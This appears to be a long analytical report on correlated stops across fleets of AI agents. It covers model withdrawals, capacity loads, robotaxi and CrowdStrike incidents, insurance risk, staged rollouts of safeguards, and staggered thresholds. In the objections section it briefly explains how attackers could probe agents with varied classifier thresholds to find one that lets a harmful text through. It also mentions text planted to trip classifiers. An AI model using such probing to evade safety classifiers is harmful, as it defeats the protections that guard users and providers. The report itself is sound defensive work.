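Anthropic's two statements give no count of the tasks that stopped partway, so we don't know how many invoices, code changes or customer replies were left unfinished, although we know to the minute when one man's access ended. The episode is good evidence that a provider can stop a whole fleet in an evening, but we can learn little from it about how that would affect businesses that had relied on the model for a year.

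### The arithmetic of substitution

How much a withdrawal harms the remaining models depends on how much work the withdrawn one did and how busy the others already were. Let *s* be the withdrawn model's share of all demand, and let *u* be the utilization of the others, meaning the fraction of their capacity already in use. If total demand is 1, the others were serving 1 − *s* of it, so their capacity is (1 − *s*) ÷ *u*. When all the demand moves to them, their load becomes:

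new load = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) ÷ u] = u ÷ (1 − s)

The remaining models can't handle a load above 1, which occurs when *s* is greater than 1 − *u*. If they ran at 75% of capacity before the withdrawal (*u* = 0.75) and the withdrawn model carried 30% of demand (*s* = 0.3), the new load is 0.75 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.07. Demand then exceeds capacity by about 7%, and one request in 15 goes unserved.

The next table keeps *u* at 0.75. Its third column uses the textbook formula for a single-server queue, in which the average wait is proportional to load ÷ (1 − load). Real model services have many servers, so their waits would stay short up to a higher load and then rise more steeply.

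| Withdrawn share *s* | New load on the others | Average wait, compared with before | Requests they cannot serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 1.7 times | None |
| 20% | 0.94 | 5 times | None |
| 25% | 1.00 | Keeps growing | None on average |
| 30% | 1.07 | Keeps growing | 7% |
| 40% | 1.25 | Keeps growing | 20% |

Problems can start well before the load reaches 1. At a withdrawn share of 20%, every request still gets an answer, but agents with tight time limits, including some that never used the withdrawn model, may halt because the answers come too late. Programs that time out and retry also add to the load, as in a retry storm.

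The formula assumes that operators spread evenly over the remaining models, but they may not, particularly if an error message directs them all to the same one. If one fallback model previously carried a share *b* of total demand at utilization *u*, and receives all the displaced demand, its load becomes *u*(1 + *s* ÷ *b*). With *b* at 20% and the other numbers unchanged, the load is 0.75 × 2.5, or about 1.9 times its capacity. The fallback would have to turn away almost half its requests while other models had capacity to spare.

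In the other direction, the formula leaves out the servers that the withdrawn model no longer needs. Suppose both models need the same hardware per request and had been equally busy. If the provider moves a fraction *f* of the idle servers to the remaining models, the load is:

new load = u ÷ (1 − s + fs)

In the example with a load of 1.07, moving one-sixth of the idle servers lowers the load to exactly 1, and moving all of them returns it to 0.75. A provider can do this when an order bans a model and leaves its hardware alone, as in June, but not when the servers have failed. Moving servers takes time, and it doesn't help operators who switch to a different provider, because the idle servers stay with the first one.

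### Errors on the fallback model

Opus 4.8 did have elevated errors after the cutoff. IsDown's copy of the status log lists them from 22:03 Eastern time on 12 June, four minutes after Willison's request failed. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for a little over half an hour on 16 June. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another 42 minutes of elevated errors that night.

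This may be the surge that the formula predicts, but the evidence does not prove it. The same log lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic gave no cause in its report on the 42-minute incident. According to an AI-generated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), users saw "overloaded" errors, which would fit a shortage of capacity. But the displaced users had lost Fable 5 four days earlier, and a model that had been public for three days may have carried too small a share of demand to overload anything.

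Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 after its return is a better hint that spare capacity was scarce. The company included the model in standard subscriptions for only a week and then charged for it separately. Android Authority (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer expected it to come back to those plans when "capacity allows". If the company was that short of capacity in July, withdrawing a model that customers had used heavily for months could have pushed the others past their limit.

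Losing a whole provider would be worse. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers. If those three were the same size, each would have about 27%, and the rest of the market could absorb the loss of one only if it normally ran below 73% of capacity. This estimate is rough because a provider's share of deployments may differ from its share of traffic.

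Trout and colleagues are somewhat reassured because, they say, most application developers keep "hot backups" (alternatives ready for immediate use) with other providers. A chart in Messer's (2026) opinion piece, *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, shows the share of enterprises running three or more families of models rising from 68% to 81%. But a firm may use one family for code and another for customer letters without being able to swap them. Even a perfect backup draws on the same spare capacity as everyone else's. Testing it when demand is low shows whether it can do the work, but not whether there will be enough capacity when many operators switch at once.

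Trout and colleagues similarly argue that the existing defences, such as rate limits and switching to smaller models, mainly help single organizations manage their own load. They suggest standard rerouting protocols to distribute displaced demand across providers. These would solve the overload when a fallback receives 1.9 times the load it can handle while its rivals are half idle, but they could not create capacity if the total load exceeded the total capacity.

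### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

Software agents can at least be switched to another model. A driverless car that stops on a bridge has no second driver to take over, so people nearby have to handle the resulting work.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 20:57 and sent officers out along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer puts the number of cars at 100 or more.

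Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. The police said nobody was injured. As in San Francisco, the emergency services had to take on extra work at short notice because a company's fleet had stopped.

It is not known whether a safeguard acted. The police spoke of a "system failure", and on 1 April the cause was still under investigation. Baidu did not immediately respond to Reuters. The police description could fit two different events. A central server or network may have failed and left the cars unable to drive, in which case the failure of shared infrastructure alone stopped them. Or the cars may have detected a fault or a lost connection and followed a built-in rule to stop, in which case one signal triggered the same safeguard in a hundred cars.

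An AI-generated summary beside the Caixin story says that the failure "triggered safety stops", but this isn't enough to establish that a rule stopped the cars. The summary is marked as for reference only, and the police briefing, as Caixin reports it, doesn't mention safety stops. If a rule did stop the cars, Baidu should change where they stop.

The regulatory response extended beyond Baidu. Gioino (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that Beijing suspended all new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks later. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension took no additional cars out of service, but it also held back Baidu's competitors, whose cars had kept moving that night. A regulator that suspects a shared weakness may have good reason to do this. Companies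 that plan to expand therefore face the risk that a rival's mass stop can halt their growth.

### Withdrawal as an insured risk

Insurers use the term *accumulation risk* for the danger that one event will lead to claims from many customers at once. Trout and colleagues list the abrupt withdrawal of a widely used model as one source of this risk, along with cloud outages and court rulings that change everyone's liability at the same time.

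To see why insurers worry, suppose one covers 1,000 businesses for up to $10 million each. If each business has a 1% chance of a claim in a year and the claims are independent, about ten will claim, for a total of up to about $100 million. Now suppose 300 of the businesses depend on one model and the provider withdraws it. The insurer could face 300 claims at once, worth up to $3 billion. Selling more policies doesn't reduce the danger if the new customers use the same model, as with the losses that Nagaraj and Lee studied.

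A withdrawal can lead to two kinds of insurance claim. One is for business lost while agents are stopped. The other comes later, if the replacement model makes mistakes that harm someone. Trout and colleagues describe the effect of a withdrawal as a shift in many businesses' "risk profiles", which fits the second kind well because the insurer set the price by judging the original agent and now covers a different one.

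According to the report, insurers currently protect themselves in two crude ways: they keep coverage limits low, in the tens of millions of dollars, and they exclude events such as large-scale outages at the model's supplier. The report recommends continuing to exclude such losses while they remain uninsurable. An operator may therefore be insured against its agent's mistakes but not against an outage that takes the agent offline.

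Exclusions can also be hard to apply. Suppose the dental firm's agent moves to Opus 4.8 during a withdrawal and writes faulty login code. The insurer might blame the withdrawal, which its policy excludes, while the firm blames an ordinary programming error, which the policy covers. Trout and colleagues note that without detailed logs, claims staff cannot trace a failure to its source. An operator that records which model handled each step will be much better able to argue its case.

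To offer broader cover, insurers would need to know how many of their customers depend on each provider, which the report says nobody systematically tracks. It also calls for catastrophe scenarios with estimates of the largest probable loss, like those insurers already use for cyberattacks. The substitution formula could supply part of such a scenario if providers disclosed their utilization.

The report's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the many co-authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their interest in a large insurance market is a reason for caution about their forecast that cover worth billions is achievable by 2030. It is less of a reason to doubt what they say about the exclusions, which they present as a shortcoming of their own industry.

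### Tested fallbacks and notice periods

To prepare for a withdrawal, an operator needs to know where it uses the model. Forrester advises listing every workflow that has a specific model's name written into it, and asking suppliers which models their products contain. A firm that has never signed a contract with Anthropic may still depend on it through its accounting software. The National Law Review also advises checking aliases and routing rules, since a program can call a model through a general name that someone else has assigned to it.

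Gartner recommends ranking workflows by how critical they are, how independently the agent acts, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how much the workflow depends on the particular model. For each workflow, the operator can then switch to an approved replacement, pause the work or return it to people, instead of accepting the provider's automatic fallback for everything. A shop might let any competent model answer questions about opening hours, but pause the agent that issues refunds until someone has tested the replacement.

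Pausing some work also relieves the remaining models. In the example with a load of 1.07, the displaced operators bring 30% of total demand, and the remaining models have room for about 23%. If the displaced operators pause a little over a fifth of their work, the rest just fits, but they would need to pause more to keep waits short. A single operator gains little by pausing its own work, so operators are more likely to do so if the provider gives urgent traffic priority or charges less for work that can wait.

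Returning work to people has limits too. An accounts department that gave its invoices to an agent last year may no longer have anyone who knows the old procedure. If many agents hand back their tasks together, the staff face a queue like the one the reviewers faced in the previous section.

A fallback needs testing with real tasks, because models differ in how they use tools and what they refuse. In IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*, one consultant recommends that firms define their critical workflows in a continuity plan and try the plan out. An operator can keep testing at little expense by sending, say, 2% of harmless daily work to the fallback model all year, so that it discovers a broken connection before it needs the fallback. The test should include moving half-finished tasks, since many agents will be partway through one when a model disappears.

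When a provider retires an old model on schedule, operators have time for all this. Claude Marketplaces (2026), a newsletter for Claude users, reported that calls to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 would return errors from 9:00 Pacific time on 15 June, with no automatic fallback. The recommended successors were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The retirement came three days into the Fable 5 suspension, so two groups of agents had reason to move to Opus 4.8 in the same week.

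Notice spreads the load only if operators act on it. If 10,000 deployments move evenly over 60 days, about 170 switch each day. If the operators of half of them ignore the notice, 5,000 fail in the same minute on the last day, much as they would have with no notice. A provider could prevent this by giving customers different final dates, or by switching the old model off for ten minutes a week before withdrawing it, so that forgotten agents fail briefly while their operators still have time to move them.

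An emergency withdrawal cannot come with 60 days' notice, because a model that is helping people attack hospitals, for example, could go on helping them for those two months. Forrester also points out that the law may forbid a vendor to warn its customers. Gartner advises firms to check their contracts for clauses on availability and events beyond the vendor's control, because most agreements were not written with a government suspension in mind. A good clause might get a customer its money back, but it would not complete the work that the withdrawal interrupted, such as a tax return.

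In some emergencies, a provider could refuse new tasks at once but give running ones a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point. The provider would have to limit this grace period carefully, since an attacker's task may be among those still running, and an order that takes effect immediately may not allow one at all. Checkpoints are safer to rely on, because agents that save their progress as they go don't need a grace period.

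The return of a model also needs planning. If every operator switches back in the hour when access resumes, the restored model gets a surge like the one its replacements got. Cosmic left its customers to change each agent's setting by hand, which is tedious but staggers the agents' return.

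## Staged rollouts and spread-out thresholds

Cosmic's customers returned to Fable 5 at different times only because each had to change a setting by hand. Providers and operators can also stagger changes deliberately. A provider can release a changed safeguard to a few agents first, so that a faulty rule does limited damage. Agents can also have different trigger levels, so that one signal does not stop them all at once.

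### How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new version of a safeguard to successive parts of the fleet. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, describes the method as a comparison between two groups at the same time. A small first group, called the canary group, gets the change, while the rest, called the control, keeps the old version. If the canary group does much worse, the engineers roll back to the old version. Otherwise, they extend the change to a larger group and compare again.

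Google warns against replacing the old version everywhere and comparing results before and after, because too much else changes over time. For example, if a provider releases a new refusal rule on a Monday, agents may stop more often than on Sunday because more firms are open. Running the old and new versions side by side avoids this problem, because the extra Monday activity affects both groups.

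The engineers also need separate figures for each group. In an example from Google, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which engineers could easily mistake for ordinary errors.

Safeguards are harder to judge than most software because a stricter safeguard is supposed to stop more agents, so a rise in stops is not necessarily a fault. Someone has to read a sample of the additional stops and decide how many were false positives. A safeguard that has become too weak is even harder to notice, because harmful requests are rare and a small canary group may receive none. The provider has to test for that separately, with attacks it already knows.

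A plan for a fleet of 10,000 agents might look like this:

| Agents with the new rule | Minimum time | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour | No crashes and no obvious jump in stops |
| 500 | 24 hours | Few additional stops, and reviewers find most of them justified |
| 2,500 | 24 hours | The same for each type of work, such as coding or purchasing |
| 10,000 | | The old rule stays available for a quick rollback |

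Long tasks may need a longer canary period. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, and keeping each unit in the same group throughout. If an agent needs three days to prepare a bid for a building contract, a 24-hour test cannot show whether the new rule lets it finish. If the agent's rules change halfway through the task, nobody can tell which version caused a stop.

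A rollback prevents further wrong stops but does not restart tasks that have already stopped. Those tasks still need checkpoints and perhaps a person to sort them out.

### How many agents a test needs

Suppose the old rule stops 1% of agents an hour and a fault in the new one raises this to 3%. In a canary group of 100 agents, the engineers would see about three stops in an hour instead of one, which could easily be chance. In a group of 500, they would see about 15 instead of five.

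The next table shows how often a simple alarm would be wrong after one hour, if agents stop independently.

| | 100 canary agents | 500 canary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stops with the old rule | 1 | 5 |
| Expected stops with the faulty rule | 3 | 15 |
| Engineers roll back at | 3 or more | 10 or more |
| Chance of rolling back a harmless change | 8% | 3% |
| Chance of missing the fault | 42% | 7% |

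Watching 100 agents for five hours gives about as much information as watching 500 for one hour. The harm is also about the same, since the faulty rule causes around ten extra stops either way. If the whole fleet had the rule, it would cause about 200 extra stops an hour.

A longer test can detect smaller faults. Over 24 hours, 500 agents under the old rule would stop about 120 times in total, with a standard deviation of 11. A fault that raised the hourly rate from 1% to 1.3% would cause about 156 stops, an increase unlikely to occur by chance.

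These calculations assume that the canary group resembles the fleet. A rise in the average rate from 1% to 3% could mean that coding agents, a fifth of the fleet, went from 1% to 11% while the others stayed at 1%. In a random group of 500, about 100 would be coding agents, and their stops would rise from about one an hour to 11. If the provider tested the rule only on 500 customer-service agents, it would not detect the fault.

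### Rules that misfire only on a rare signal

A canary test works well for a fault that shows up every hour, but poorly for one that needs a rare signal. Suppose a new rule wrongly halts 80% of agents when a payment service sends a certain error code, and the code has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any hour. The probability that it appears during a 24-hour test is

1 − 0.999^24 ≈ 2.4%

A larger canary group does not help, because the code reaches either the whole group or none of it. Only a longer test helps, and it would have to run for about 3,000 hours, or four months, for the code to have a 95% chance of appearing. The rule would therefore usually pass its test and go to all 10,000 agents. About six weeks later, on average, the code would appear and 8,000 agents would halt.

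The provider can instead repeat the earlier experiment for measuring how many agents would stop, sending the signal to test copies under both the old and the new rule. It can replay past signals or invent new ones, such as a payment service reporting every purchase as fraudulent. If a signal halts 5% of the copies under the old rule and 80% under the new one, the engineers learn about the increase before any customer does.

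Google describes two similar techniques for ordinary software, copying live traffic to a test system and generating artificial traffic, and notes that both have weaknesses. Artificial traffic can miss events that nobody thought to include, and it might charge real credit cards when used to test a billing system. Test copies of agents therefore need simulated tools, so that an agent that decides to pay an invoice does not actually pay it. But a simulated payment service may behave differently from the real one, particularly when something unusual goes wrong.

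### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known example of protective software reaching everyone at once comes from conventional computer security, not AI agents. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for attacks on customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update to help detect new attack techniques, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later.

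Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had affected about 8.5 million devices by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems failed. A congressman cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

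CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of detection rule that was defined with 21 inputs, while the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as each rule accepted any value in the 21st field, because the program never had to read it. But one of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value there. The program tried to read an input that did not exist, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

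This was a failure of protective software rather than a safeguard working as its author intended, but it shows what a staged rollout can catch and what it can miss. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, and the version with the mismatch passed through that process in February because no rule yet used the 21st field. The automated tests also missed the fault because all 12 test cases accepted any value in that field. Four rules of the same type then worked properly in March and April.

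The July update, by contrast, crashed computers almost at once, so a canary group would very probably have revealed the fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and had taken the same 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But the company treated such updates as configuration data, not code, and sent them to all customers "in one session", as its senior vice president Adam Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security.

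Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. At first, people had to fix them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages too. After internal tests, an update goes first to customers who have chosen to receive it early, and later to everyone else. Engineers watch each group for a while before releasing the update to the next, and CrowdStrike lists sudden increases in false positives among the problems that this should catch. Customers can also delay or decline the updates. The company now also tests each field with a specific value, the kind of test that would have found the mismatch in February.

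Other security companies have also had to adopt staged rollouts. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) reports that members of its programme for security vendors must release updates gradually, to successive groups, and monitor the results. CrowdStrike says it meets the new standards. Cloud companies that resell AI models could set a similar condition for changes to safety classifiers.

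It is hard to estimate how much staged releases would help. Google says that most of its incidents begin with new software or a changed configuration. According to *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The estimate is the company's own and comes from a different business, but it suggests that many faults would still get through.

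Releasing a change to some customers first is not enough without a control group. Anthropic had none when it restored Fable 5 to its own services before restoring it on other clouds, because no agent was still using the model with the old classifier.

### Giving each agent its own threshold

A staged rollout helps with changes the provider makes, but not with outside signals, such as a payment fault that reaches every agent in the same minute. The agents need to react differently from one another to such signals, and one way to achieve this is to give each agent a randomized threshold, a trigger level drawn separately from a range.

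If the levels are spread evenly over a range of width *w*, and a shock exceeds the lowest level by *x*, then

fraction of agents that stop = x ÷ w

as long as *x* is no greater than *w*. Beyond that, every agent stops.

In the earlier example of a thousand deployments, every operator capped daily spending at 1.5 times the normal amount. Suppose the caps range evenly from 1.25 to 1.75 instead, so that *w* is 0.5. If an update raises consumption to 1.6 times normal, *x* is 0.35 and 70% of the deployments stop before midnight, compared with all of them under the shared cap.

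| Rise in consumption | Deployments that stop with a shared cap of 1.5 | Deployments that stop with caps from 1.25 to 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None |
| 40% | None | 30% |
| 60% | All, at 22:30 | 70%, from 18:45 onwards |
| 100% | All, at 18:00 | All, between 15:00 and 21:00 |

Spreading the caps does not make stops rarer overall. With spread caps, a 40% rise stops 300 deployments that would have kept working under the shared cap. If every rise between 25% and 75% were equally likely, either arrangement would stop half the deployments on average, but the shared cap would stop all or none of them each time, while the spread caps would usually stop only some.

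That is often a good trade-off. If 300 of a thousand shops lose their ordering agents, suppliers can probably handle the resulting phone calls. But it is a bad trade-off for an operator that draws a cap of 1.25 and doesn't benefit from the fleet's stability, so operators have little reason to choose a low cap voluntarily.

After a large shock, spreading out the thresholds changes only when deployments stop. If consumption doubles, every deployment still stops, but about three stop each minute over six hours instead of a thousand at 18:00. This helps the people who handle the stopped tasks, much as random delays help when tasks resume.

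Spreading out thresholds works for rules that compare a number with a limit, such as spending, waiting time or a classifier's score. It can't be applied to a rule such as "never retry a payment whose outcome is unclear", because there is no number to vary. Error counts can vary only in whole steps, since an agent can halt after three or four errors but not after three and a half. Even with a classifier's score, spreading the thresholds helps only in close cases, as does random word choice.

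### When stops cause more stops

In a cascade, unlike in the cases so far, the size of the shock depends on how many agents stop. Suppose freight companies' agents halt when too many of their messages go unanswered, and their limits are spread evenly from 10% to 50%. A network fault leaves 22% of messages unanswered. That is 12 percentage points above the lowest limit, in a range 40 points wide, so 30% of the agents halt.

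But halted agents do not answer messages either. Let *k* be the amount that would be added to the shock if the whole fleet stopped. If 16% of the messages go to other agents in the fleet, and the network fault did not affect those, *k* is 16 points. When 30% of the agents halt, they add 0.3 × 16, or 4.8 points, and the total stopped rises to 42%. These further halts add a little more, and the process continues until the fraction stopped, *f*, satisfies

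f = (x + kf) ÷ w

which gives

f = x ÷ (w − k)

In the example, this is 12 ÷ (40 − 16), or 50%. The formula holds while *x* is less than *w* − *k*. Any larger shock stops every agent. If *w* is no greater than *k*, any shock that stops the first few agents eventually stops all of them, because each group that stops causes another group at least as large to stop.

| Width of the range, *w* | Agents that halt at first | Agents that halt in the end |
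|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 15% | 19% |
| 60 points | 20% | 27% |
| 40 points | 30% | 50% |
| 28 points | 43% | 100% |
| 16 points | 75% | 100% |

All these ranges start at a limit of 10%, so the wider ones also have a higher average limit. If every agent instead had a limit of 30%, the average of the 40-point range, the fault would not halt any of them. Spreading the limits around that average gave some agents limits low enough for the fault to halt them, which started the cascade.

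Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows that changing one person's threshold can change what a whole crowd does. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person.

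His general rule is *r*(*t*+1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the share of people rioting at step *t* and *F*[*r*(*t*)] is the share whose threshold is at or below *r*(*t*). The formula for the freight agents follows from the same rule but adds the network fault to the effect of the stopped agents.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above that, the number jumped to nearly 100, because the wider spread supplied enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest. Similarly, although a shared threshold can make a whole fleet stop at once, spreading the thresholds out can create a chain in which each group of agents that stops sets off the next.

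A gap between thresholds can keep one group of agents from triggering the rest. Suppose half the freight agents halt when 20% of messages go unanswered and the other half halt at 40%. If a fault leaves 30% unanswered, the more sensitive half halts, which adds eight percentage points and brings the total to 38%. The other half keeps working. If the thresholds were instead spread evenly from 10% to 50%, the same fault would halt 83% of the agents. But relying on the gap requires a good estimate of *k*. If the sensitive half added 11 points instead of eight, every agent would halt.

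In most fleets today, *k* is probably small, because operators rarely connect their agents to one another deliberately. It can also be negative. If agents halt because a booking service is overloaded, each halted agent sends fewer requests, so the service recovers a little and the remaining agents can continue. Spread-out thresholds work best when *k* is negative. With a shared threshold, all the agents would halt together, even though the service could have handled the load if only a fifth of them had halted.

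### The 50.2 hertz problem

Germany's electricity grid had this difficulty with solar panels. Europe's grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz, which rises when power stations supply more electricity than people use. Döring, of the energy consultancy Ecofys, explains that rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This made sense for a single generator, since switching it off reduces the surplus, and solar power was a negligible part of the grid at the time.

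It then grew so much that a rise to 50.2 hertz could have removed far more power than the surplus that caused the rise. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, compares the capacity that might have switched off with that of about nine to 13 large power plants. The European grid's reserve could cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts, so the ministry could not rule out a power failure. The inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, would all have worked as the rules required.

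An ordinance that came into force in July 2012 required owners and grid companies to change, within three years, systems that had started operating before 2012. According to the trade magazine pv Europe, older inverters now shut down at different frequencies instead of all at 50.2 hertz. If the new settings were spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 hertz, for example, a rise to 50.3 hertz would switch off a tenth of the capacity, which would help bring the frequency down before the other inverters reached their limits.

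Newer inverters reduce their output continuously as the grid frequency rises, according to Clean Energy Wire, instead of switching off at a single threshold. This is better than staggered switching because no single system has to stop completely. Some agents could also respond gradually. For example, a purchasing agent could place fewer orders as a supplier's error rate rises, instead of ordering as normal until the fourth error and then halting.

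Changing the inverters was slow and expensive. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that the solar retrofit would cost €65–175 million, excluding some of the management costs. The grid companies had to pay for it. Two years after the ordinance, pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work was delayed because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, which limited the work but left many small inverters with the old setting.

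An AI provider could change the thresholds it controls much faster, perhaps in an afternoon. Limits in operators' own programs are more like the inverters, because thousands of firms would have to find and change them. Staggering the inverters' frequencies would have been much cheaper in 2005, when there were few solar panels, and staggering the defaults in agent software is probably also much cheaper while the software is new.

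### Objections to staggering

A staged rollout leaves part of the fleet without protection against a real threat. Suppose a new classifier blocks an attack that otherwise succeeds against one unprotected agent in 10,000 each hour. Under the plan described above, with 100, 500 and then 2,500 agents protected, the attack would succeed against about 42 agents before the whole fleet had the classifier. If an immediate release had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping 8,000 agents, it would wrongly stop 80 on average. If each wrongful stop only delayed an invoice, the 42 attacks would be worse if each stole a customer database, but not if each only sent a spam message.

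Shorter stages reduce the exposure but leave less time to find faults. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike releases 10 to 12 detection updates a day. Google strongly advises testing only one change at a time, which at that rate would leave about two hours for each. Meyers said customers who choose to wait longer risk not having the latest threat information, and CrowdStrike cannot override their choice. For some threats, even an hour's delay is unacceptable, so the provider has to release the safeguard to everyone at once.

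Spread-out thresholds let attackers look for the loosest agents. Suppose every agent's classifier blocks texts that score above 0.85. An attacker's text that scores 0.88 then fails everywhere. If the thresholds instead range evenly from 0.80 to 0.90, one agent in five lets the text through, and an attacker who tries 20 agents has a 99% chance of finding one that does. Drawing a new threshold for every request would be no better, since the attacker could keep trying the same agent.

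However, a text that scores 0.83 would get past every agent with the shared threshold, whereas 30% of agents with varied thresholds would block it, and their reports could alert the provider. The provider could also vary the thresholds only in the stricter direction, between 0.75 and 0.85, so that no agent becomes easier to attack, though this would cause more false positives. On balance, it seems wiser to vary spending stops and waiting times, where a looser limit rarely helps an attacker, but not the thresholds for refusing dangerous requests.

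Staggering also treats customers unequally. Two florists could pay the same price for the same agent, and only one would find it halted on Valentine's Day. In a staged rollout, the canary group bears most of the risk of a faulty change. Microsoft advises organisations that use its Defender security software to put less valuable computers in the early groups and more valuable ones in the later groups. This is reasonable inside one company, because the same company bears the risk and gets the benefit. If an AI provider did the same with its customers, small firms would test every safeguard for the benefit of large ones.

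A provider could choose a new canary group at random for each change, which would share the risk fairly over time. It could also offer customers a discount to volunteer. Volunteers know what they have agreed to, but they may enrol only their least important agents. Meyers recommended CrowdStrike's early releases for test systems, where a fault that appears only under a real workload may not show up. Random selection gives a better test, but it is easier to justify a stopped agent to a customer who volunteered.

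Spread-out thresholds make audits harder because an auditor can no longer test one agent and assume that the others behave the same way. An operator investigating why its agent halted may also be unable to reproduce the halt on an agent with a different threshold. The provider can reduce this problem by calculating each threshold from the agent's identification number and a secret key. An auditor who has the key can then work out any agent's threshold on any day and test agents at both ends of the range. For staged rollouts, the log needs to record which version of each safeguard was active at every step. Without that record, an investigator looking into 8,000 halted agents could not tell whether the new rule or the old one had stopped them.

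## Using different models and different safeguards

Giving agents different thresholds varies only one number in a safeguard they all still share. Operators could also use different models, classifiers or programs, so that an input that stops one agent leaves another working. How much this helps depends on why the agents stop together and how often safeguards from different companies misfire on the same input.

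### Four things that can differ

| What differs between agents | Joint stops it would break up | Joint stops it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Withdrawal of one model; refusals that come from its training; an update that makes it use more tokens | Halts after an outage at a service that all the agents call |
| The safety classifier | A faulty update to one classifier; text designed to trip it | Refusals that come from the model's training; spending stops |
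| The surrounding program | Halts at the same default error limit or spending cap | Withdrawal of the model; refusals |
| The information the agent sees | False news in one feed; text planted on one web page | An error code or notice that has only one source; withdrawal of the model |

Operators can't always vary models and safeguards separately. An operator that rents a model from another provider usually gets that provider's classifier too, while the operator's agent program and data feeds stay the same.

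*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, lists six things that two such systems may share. Buying one of them from another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the model's ancestry. It usually doesn't change the training data much, because vendors' collections of public text overlap. Ghanem therefore treats a different vendor's name as weak evidence of independence.

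A conventional program that applies a fixed rule has none of a model's learned habits, so it can provide a more independent check than another model. But if thousands of operators install the same program, all its copies will return the same result at once.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method's expected reliability depends on the assumption that the versions make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

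Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

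Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding can make that comparison wrong in borderline cases. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

Ghanem draws on an explanation by Eckhardt and Lee, who pointed out that some inputs are hard for everyone. For safeguards, let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that two different safeguards wrongly stop on a given input. Then, across all inputs:

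chance that both wrongly stop = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

Suppose 1% of harmless inputs look suspicious, and each of two safeguards wrongly stops on half of those and 0.1% of the rest, or about 0.6% of all harmless inputs. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would stop on about 0.004% of harmless inputs. But if their mistakes are unrelated only within each group, both stop on about 0.25%, about 70 times as many, because each makes most of its mistakes on the suspicious-looking inputs. This can happen even when the safeguards share no code or data.

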